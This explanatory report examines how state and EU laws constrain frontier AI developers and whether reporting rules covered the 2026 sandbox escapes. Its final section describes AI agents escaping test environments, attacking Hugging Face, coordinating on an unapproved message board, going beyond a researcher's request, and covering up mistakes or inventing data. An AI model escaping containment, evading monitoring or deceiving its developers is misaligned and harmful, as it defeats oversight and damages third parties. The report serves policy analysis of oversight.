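# How far domestic law and liberal-democratic norms constrain frontier AI developers in practice

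## What counts as a constraint on an AI developer?

Frontier developers are the small number of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, answer graduate-level science questions and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws with these companies in mind, state attorneys general have sued one of them under much older law, and the companies have made their own safety promises. It is still unclear how much any of this changes what the developers or their models do, and most of the evidence dates from 2026.

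People often argue that a liberal democracy should lead in AI because law and politics constrain both its developers and its government. That argument is much weaker if those constraints are weak in practice, or if they bind the companies but not the government.

### Who the frontier developers are

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, covers nine leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are American or American-owned, Mistral is French, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese.

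Statutes identify the developers they cover mainly by a threshold of computing power, counted in arithmetic operations during training. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a public archive's copy of California's frontier AI law, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. If the company and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has heavier duties. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to belong to the Act's top category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training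 of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the Californian one.

Legislators use computing power as a proxy for what a model can do. Belfield points out that people often learn a model's capabilities only after training, whereas a company knows the size of a training run when planning it. Runs on this scale also cost so much that he estimates governments can concentrate on five to ten companies. He adds that the case for the threshold weakens if better algorithms let smaller runs produce equally capable models. To address this, one law lets the Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold, while the other only lets California's Department of Technology recommend new definitions once a year.

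### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides a model's development and use into six stages, which overlap in practice. The developer first collects and filters data. It then pre-trains the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, it alternates between further training and tests until the results meet its specifications. It then combines the model with other software, such as content filters and web search tools. The fifth stage is deployment, and the sixth is monitoring and updates.

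Developers can deploy a model externally, to customers or the public, or internally, where only their own staff and systems use it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write that companies increasingly use highly capable models internally for AI research, with limited outside oversight. These internal versions can differ substantially from the public ones. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and internal systems that can do things no customer's version can, such as launch training runs.

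Legal duties fall unevenly across these stages. Kwon and Casper compared the American and European frameworks of 2025 and found that obligations attach mainly at external release. They note that nuclear regulation, by contrast, puts inspectors on site. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer does not have to publish its report on a new model until then. For internal use, a large developer sends the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months. The statute also calls for such a developer to review those assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, but does not define the word. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have imposed duties before training began. The governor vetoed it, and the legislature left those duties out of its successor, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*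 recounts.

Whether a duty applies can depend on the stage of development. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A duty that begins at release does not cover this incident, because it happened during testing.

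### On paper and in practice

A rule constrains an AI developer in practice when it makes the developer act differently than it would have without the rule. A rule that a legislature has passed or a company has published may not meet this test. American legal scholars have drawn much the same distinction, between "law in books" and "law in action", since about 1910.

SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks (roughly, risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage). In the findings section of AGORA's copy, the legislature acknowledges that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as industry practice. The existence of a framework at one of those companies is therefore weak evidence that the law constrains it. The requirement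 might still matter by raising the standard of what they publish or by preventing them from abandoning the practice later.

There is some evidence that law affects what developers publish. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It also found that these documents sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision-making authority. The timing suggests that the deadlines prompted the changes, but it is not evidence that the frameworks changed any decision to train or release a model.

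A developer also writes its own framework and can rewrite it. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of twelve developers' frameworks, examines what share of such changes a reader could identify from the company's own account of the revision, since some accounts are more detailed than others. A company could in principle comply with the publication rules while lowering its own standard.

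It is hardest to tell what a developer would have done without a particular pressure when several arrive together. After the July attack, OpenAI said it was tightening controls on its agents and moving tests into more isolated environments (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). California didn't sue the company until 16 November, so the lawsuit cannot have caused those changes. The prospect of a lawsuit might have, and so might embarrassment, worry about customers, or a wish to avoid a repeat. Outsiders can't tell which of these mattered. The evidence is firmer when a developer behaves differently in two places with different rules, or drops an announced plan once a rule takes effect.

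Deterrence is hard to observe. When a rule deters a company from trying something, there is no event to record, so an absence of enforcement cases could mean that companies generally obey the rule, or that they generally ignore it and no one enforces it.

### The kinds of constraint

Some duties apply before release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the EU's computing threshold, or of learning that it will. Notice may therefore be due while the model is still in training.

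Liability comes after harm, or after conduct that a court finds unlawful. California's suit against OpenAI is a current example. The state alleges unfair business practices and public nuisance, meaning unreasonable interference with a right or interest shared by the public. It seeks court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. No court had ruled on the suit as of 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Liability can also constrain a company long before a verdict, if the company changes its behaviour to avoid one.

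Disclosure duties require developers to report information but don't restrict the conduct being reported. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, a narrow class of events that includes loss of control of a model causing death or bodily injury. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that under this approach the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and uses that evidence to check their claims and write better rules later. The effect of these duties therefore depends heavily on whether anyone in government can read the reports critically and act on them.

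Governments can also set conditions in the contracts they sign as customers. These conditions can add restrictions or loosen the developer's own. A defence ministry might agree to buy a model only if the supplier permits every lawful use of it, and the supplier might insist on exceptions. Anthropic, for example, keeps limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute, which mentions them while criticising the company's military work.

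A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no statute requires and no penalty directly backs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four had weakened or voided those pledges by July 2026, and some pointed to what their competitors might do. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), interpreted this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had created a durable replacement. Promises can gain legal force, though. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and California's complaint against OpenAI treats the company's safety assurances as deceptive statements to the public.

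Social and political pressure can constrain developers without any rule. The Future of Life Institute says it publishes its grades to create "reputational pressure". Officials also apply this kind of pressure. In August 2025, California's attorney general and 44 colleagues from other states and territories wrote to twelve AI companies after reports of sexually inappropriate chatbot conversations with children (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*). Their letter also reminded the companies of their existing legal duties, so it was partly a warning about liability.

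### Liberal-democratic norms, and what they bind

Liberal-democratic norms are the rule of law, individual rights, accountable government, free elections, a free press and the freedom to criticise those in power. Some are legally enforceable, such as constitutional rights. Others work through exposure and politics, as when a newspaper reports what a developer did and voters punish an official who ignored it.

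These norms may bind the developer, the model, or the government that uses or directs both, and constraining one does not by itself constrain the others. A developer is a legal person, so a court can fine it or order it to stop, but the law can affect a model's behaviour only through the training, filters and monitoring that people apply to it, and these can fail. A company that intends to obey the law can therefore still run a model that breaks into someone else's servers. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face attack evidence that capable agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times.

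SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A developer might therefore comply fully with the statute while supplying a model to a federal agency for uses the statute does not cover. Limits on those uses have to come from the Constitution, Congress, the courts or the terms of the contract.

### Who can make the rules

In the United States, the states acted first. Singer and colleagues note that California's law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the final version of its RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to write rules under the act, according to a law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). State attorneys general can also sue developers without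 any AI statute. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over alleged harms from ChatGPT before California did.

Congress can override state law by passing federal law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 it considered barring states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the proposal failed in July. The president cannot repeal a state statute, but he directs the federal agencies, which can sue states, buy models and write rules within the authority Congress has given them. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws they judged to be obstructing a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If such a challenge goes ahead, courts decide whether the state law survives. Courts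 also decide how older doctrines such as public nuisance apply to a company that tests AI agents.

The EU's AI Act applies to companies established elsewhere if they place a model on the Union market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission considers a model to have been placed on the market even if a company uses it only in internal processes, provided those processes are essential to a service the company provides to others. This interpretation would bring some internal deployment under the Act, but it is not legally binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

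Governments elsewhere can set conditions for their own markets or go to court. British Columbia, Canada, has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). China regulates the developers on its own territory. Because Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have not published full safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute attributes their ratings largely to that regulation.

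## What do the laws written for frontier AI require?

The American laws aimed at frontier developers mostly require documentation. A developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk, publish the description and send some other documents to a state office in confidence. It risks a civil penalty if a document is missing or untrue, or if it departs from what it wrote. California's SB 53 set the pattern. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act as the third law of this kind, after California's and New York's, and the definitions in the three texts are nearly identical. The EU's AI Act requires many of the same documents but gives the regulator more power to act on them.

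### Who SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) divides frontier developers into two tiers: large frontier developers, which meet the thresholds of both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and smaller ones, which meet only the first.

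Under SB 53, companies in the lower tier must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report dangers. But the law's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A start-up with little revenue that trained a frontier-scale model on investors' money would break the law by concealing a critical safety incident, but SB 53 sets no fine for it. The main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois have the same limit. A state might still act against such a company under other laws, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place.

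### A standard that the developer writes

The main duty is for each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds the company uses to decide that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies when a model crosses one, and how it reviews both before it releases the model or uses it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the company's internal governance, its response to incidents, its use of outside assessors, and its security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The remaining subjects are national and international standards, how the company updates the document, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

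The statute lets the company decide the substance of all ten items. It sets no capability threshold, requires no particular mitigation from every developer and defines no level of risk as too high. Even on outside assessors, a company must only describe its approach to using them and does not have to hire any.

Suppose one developer promises in its framework never to release a model until an outside laboratory has tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons, and another promises only to seek outside expertise where appropriate. If both release a model without any outside test, the first has broken its framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million, while the second has probably not broken its own. The law therefore makes specific promises enforceable, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to make fewer of them. The law does set a minimum, though a low one,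 since a framework that left out thresholds altogether would not comply.

A developer that changes its framework has to publish and justify the change, but no official has to approve it, and the laws don't require the new version to be as strict as the old one. A developer that expects to miss one of its own commitments could amend the commitment first, though it would have to explain the change publicly.

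Companies also decide when some of the requirements apply. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, and a large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough.

### The reports

A smaller developer's transparency report must give only basic product information: a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and list the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in the "system card" that the major companies already publish with their models. Developers can publish the report when they release the model, so officials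 may have no chance to read it before customers have the model.

Developers send the confidential summaries about internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services. A developer can replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by telling the Office in writing. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same Office within 15 days, but if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Incident reports are also exempt from public-records law. From 1 January 2027 the Office will send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated incidents.

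The ban on false statements reinforces the other requirements. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. Good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time are exempt. Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

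Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which increases with the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A federal agency could therefore use its contract terms to exempt its own supplier from part of the state law.

### New York and Illinois

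New York's original 2025 bill was stronger. It would have banned the release of any model that its developer determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, according to *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* by the legislative tracker MultiState. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and negotiated an amendment with lawmakers (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which carried that amendment, replaced the earlier article with a text that closely follows SB 53 and has no ban on release.

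The amended act is still somewhat tighter than California's. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. It needs the agreement of the state's new AI office to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As codified, *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" each subject, while California's version requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. New York's wording gives the state a better argument against a vague framework, though no court has yet ruled on how much difference it makes.

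New York's office also has broader rulemaking power than California's Office of Emergency Services, which can write rules only to recognise equivalent federal reporting standards. New York's office may add reporting and publication requirements where they would help safety and transparency, for example on what a developer discloses after an incident. The duties could therefore grow without another vote in the legislature. The rulemaking clause covers implementing the act and extending disclosure, so it would be a weak basis for a rule that set a maximum level of risk.

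Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement and some other duties begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The firm finds no similar audit requirement in California or New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the requirement as a move away from relying solely on documents that developers create.

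The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the text before final passage), requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have relevant technical experience, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what it published, but can require the auditor to read it on the developer's premises and take no copies.

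The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's framework and disclosure duties and explains any material departures. The report also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can request the report, but they too are entitled only to a redacted version.

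This fixes one weakness of the Californian model, since an outside auditor now checks whether the company follows its framework. It doesn't fix the other, because an auditor who finds that a developer has followed a lax framework must still report compliance. The review of internal controls goes further than a checklist, and a critical auditor could use it to embarrass a company, but the engrossed text does not require the auditor to give an opinion on whether a model is safe enough to release.

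### California's laws on auditing

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two more California bills, both about the people who check AI companies. The first requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company they are auditing or take on an audit where a financial or business tie would impair their independence. The agency can investigate complaints, remove auditors from the registry and refer cases to the attorney general.

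The other law, SB 813, covers independent verification organisations. The office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" for assessing AI systems, with requirements on the verifiers' expertise, methods and independence. CIO Dive reported at signing that SB 813 establishes how these organisations can assess models and AB 1405 creates the registry. Neither law requires a frontier developer to commission an audit.

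SB 813 may still help close the gap in SB 53. The law sets up working groups to help identify AI safety standards. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill, a covered audit could be either a check that a system complies with state law or an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The second kind would measure a model against a benchmark that its developer had not written, which none of the other American laws described here offers. But a developer with a poor model can decline such an assessment unless some other rule, an insurer or a large customer requires it.

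| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Start | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports within 15 days (24 hours if life is at imminent risk), no false statements | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
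| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a filed disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for filings | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for filing failures |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As New York, plus an annual independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Attorney general; emergency management agency for filings | As New York |
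| California SB 813 | Verification organisations, and developers that choose to use them | Expertise, sound methods and independence of verifiers | Signed 9 September 2026 | Government Operations Agency directs the scheme | None for a developer that stays out |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration, independence, signed audit reports | 1 January 2029 | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |
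| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Models on the EU market; added duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary; for systemic risk also evaluation, mitigation, incident reports and security | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The EU's AI Act

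The European rules for general-purpose models also have two tiers, but a model's tier depends on its power and reach, not on the provider's revenue. Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation ready for the Commission's AI Office, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

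Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. On mitigation, SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its approach and then follow it. The Act makes mitigation itself a legal duty. It doesn't say how much is enough, but the Commission can argue that a company did too little, even if the company did everything it had promised.

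The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply and show this by other means.

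Signatories to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to write a framework with their own risk tiers and to examine at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. They also commit to go ahead with a model's development, release or use only if they judge the risks acceptable, and to send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they place it on the market. As under California's law, the developer sets the criteria and makes the judgement, but the AI Office receives the full reasoning, while California's public gets a summary.

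The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, four of the nine leading developers that the Future of Life Institute rates. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went beyond the Act. The other three developers, all Chinese, were not on the list.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers, demand documents, and evaluate models itself or through appointed experts. It can require access to a model for an evaluation, including to its source code, and can also fine a provider that refuses to cooperate. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

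### Whether an authority can stop a model

None of the American statutes contains an express power to halt a training run, suspend internal use or block a release. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and can pass them to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies, but it cannot order a developer to act on them. The attorney general can seek money after a violation, but an injunction would have to come from other law. SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate the people who check models and, according to their official descriptions, add no power to halt a model.

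New York comes closest to requiring a licence, at least in its wording. The codified *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars large frontier developers from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This covers training and internal use as well as release. But the statement consists of names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and the section gives the office no safety grounds for rejecting one. The listed sanction for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees owed. Illinois has nearly the same provision, but requires renewal every year instead of every two.

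The EU's Act goes further. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a released model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it, and a provider that ignores the request risks a fine at the full rate. The Commission has much less power before release. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and nothing in it expressly allows the Commission to stop a training run. Article 93 applies to internal use only if the Commission is right that some in-house models count as being on the market.

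### The case for disclosure

The California Legislature explained its choice of this design in the opening findings of SB 53. It found that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. It said that mandatory, standardised reporting would give officials timely information, that incident reports would alert them to new dangers as they emerged, and that the law could keep up with frontier development without burdening smaller companies. The Legislature credited a policy working group whose report the governor had recently released. This is the "trust but verify" approach that Singer and colleagues describe.

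The argument for disclosure laws is that developers know far more about their models than legislators do, and that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities is young. A safety standard written into statute in 2025 might have required the wrong tests, or become obsolete before a court could apply it. A disclosure law lets the state put off firmer rules until it knows which practices work. Publication also lets rivals copy better tests, researchers point out weak thresholds, and employees compare the published framework with what happens at work.

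The objection is that disclosure rules do not require any particular level of safety. A company can accurately report a serious risk, follow a framework that tolerates it, and release the model legally. The legislature came close to conceding this in its last finding, which is that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the operative sections impose no general duty of care. New York's original ban on unreasonable risk would have come closer to imposing one. But according to MultiState, the developer would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable, so a company that underestimated its model's risk could still have released it.

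Both sides have a point, and they disagree largely about timing. If models improve slowly and early accidents are small, a state can reasonably learn from reports before it sets limits. Waiting is harder to justify if the first serious accident might be the catastrophe that the law defines. It also matters whether anyone verifies what developers report. SB 53 had mostly left verification to the developers, and McNerney pressed for outside assessment. His office's statement on the signing, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, says his bill codifies a main recommendation of the governor's panel.

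The states have barely started gathering evidence. California's first annual summary of incidents and its first official advice on whether to update SB 53's definitions are due around 1 January 2027. New York's office will begin its annual reports, which can recommend amendments to the act, in 2028, and Illinois will follow by the start of 2029.

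## Did those laws cover the break-ins by AI agents in 2026?

The laws probably didn't cover the break-ins, or at least not clearly. Three American laws require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but only California's was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California said the break-in fell below its reporting threshold. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way, so their laws would have raised the same doubts if they had been in force.

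### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no route to the open internet. The agents got out of the sandbox and then into Hugging Face's systems. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

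Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself. It disclosed the breach on 16 July and described more than 17,000 automated actions carried out within a few hours. OpenAI traced the attack to its own test on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

On 26 August, OpenAI's fuller account came out alongside independent reports by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were after the answers to the test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

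### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out SB 53's definition in an analysis of the bill. An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any of four categories:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
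- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares this definition with what was publicly known in late July. It rules out the first three categories because each requires actual harm, and this attack had caused limited financial loss and no physical injury. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control in the ordinary sense, but under the statute a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone.

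The category for catastrophic risk comes close to covering the July attack. Its listed routes to such a risk include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control, and the attack seems to fit both. But the attack fell far short of the statute's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage. The legislature had therefore foreseen this kind of event, but made it reportable under that category only if the harm reached that threshold.

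The remaining category covers deception and applies only if an incident meets all three of its elements. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But Arnold and Llerena note that the agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and that public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide their actions. METR's later finding about the unapproved message board strengthens the case that the agents subverted a control. It doesn't settle whether they did so by deception, because software can get past a barrier without misleading anyone.

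KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena read the exception for evaluations more narrowly, and the statutory wording supports them. The exception covers an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, while OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment. An experiment at Anthropic fits the exception better. In April, according to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then went further than the researcher had asked by building a route to the wider internet.

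Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential consequences of its actions, and a break-in with modest losses falls far short of mass casualties. A lawyer for the state could answer that the requirement concerns the risk the incident demonstrated rather than the losses it caused. Hundreds of agents had escaped their developer's control and attacked a real company without human direction, which combines two of the statute's routes to catastrophe. This argument has some merit, and the August reports strengthened it.

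California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported on 9 September in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is not a court ruling, and a judge might read the law's deception category differently. But the state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and a developer has little reason to file one when the state has said that a break-in by about 700 agents doesn't qualify.

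The definition is also somewhat circular. A company must know whether its model used deception, and whether the incident shows an increased risk of catastrophe, before it can tell whether it has to report. A report and a follow-up investigation ought to answer those questions.

The state would not have learned much from a mandatory report either. SB 53 requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still need to know, including how secure the sandbox was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and what safeguards it would add before it resumed testing. The report would also have been confidential, so the public learned more from the companies' voluntary statements than it would have from the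 filing.

### How lawmakers narrowed the definition

SB 53's harm requirement came partly from late bargaining. The committee's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025 lists changes lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". One change narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident to incidents that "actually result in harm". The words "death or bodily injury" now limit both the model-weights and loss-of-control categories. If the amendment added those words to the loss-of-control category, California would have had a much stronger claim to a report on the Hugging Face attack under the earlier text.

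The same round of changes dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill. Anthropic and a coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups supported it. The committee warned, however, that some advocates might not have had time to react to amendments printed only days earlier.

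The result fits poorly with the legislature's stated aim of alerting officials to new dangers as they emerge. A category that requires an injury can give them little early warning, and they would probably hear about a model that killed dozens of people even without a reporting law.

### What other developers disclosed

OpenAI had disclosed another escape on 20 July, the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. KQED reported that the company had paused a different unreleased model after it got out of a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That case seems even further from the statutory threshold, since it involved no reported attack on another company.

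Anthropic followed on 30 July, disclosing that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to a July Anadolu Agency report. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* also describes the three breaches. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, writes that Meta disclosed a similar breakout at around the same time and that none of these events triggered California's law. The companies disclosed the incidents voluntarily, Anthropic more than three months after the earliest of the evaluations.

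When KQED reviewed the field in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED cautioned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers was not evidence that their models had stayed contained. Meta disclosed a failure soon afterwards, which supported this warning. Counting public disclosures measures candour as well as safety, so a company that discloses nothing can look safer than one that investigates its own tests and publishes the results.

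Developers also see warning signs that involve no break-in. In mid-September, OpenAI published six reports of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developer intended. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, they included cases of agents covering up mistakes and presenting invented data as fact. Covering up a mistake fits the ordinary meaning of deception better than anything clearly established about the July attack, but it is reportable only if it also subverts the developer's controls or monitoring and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

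### Proposals to change the law

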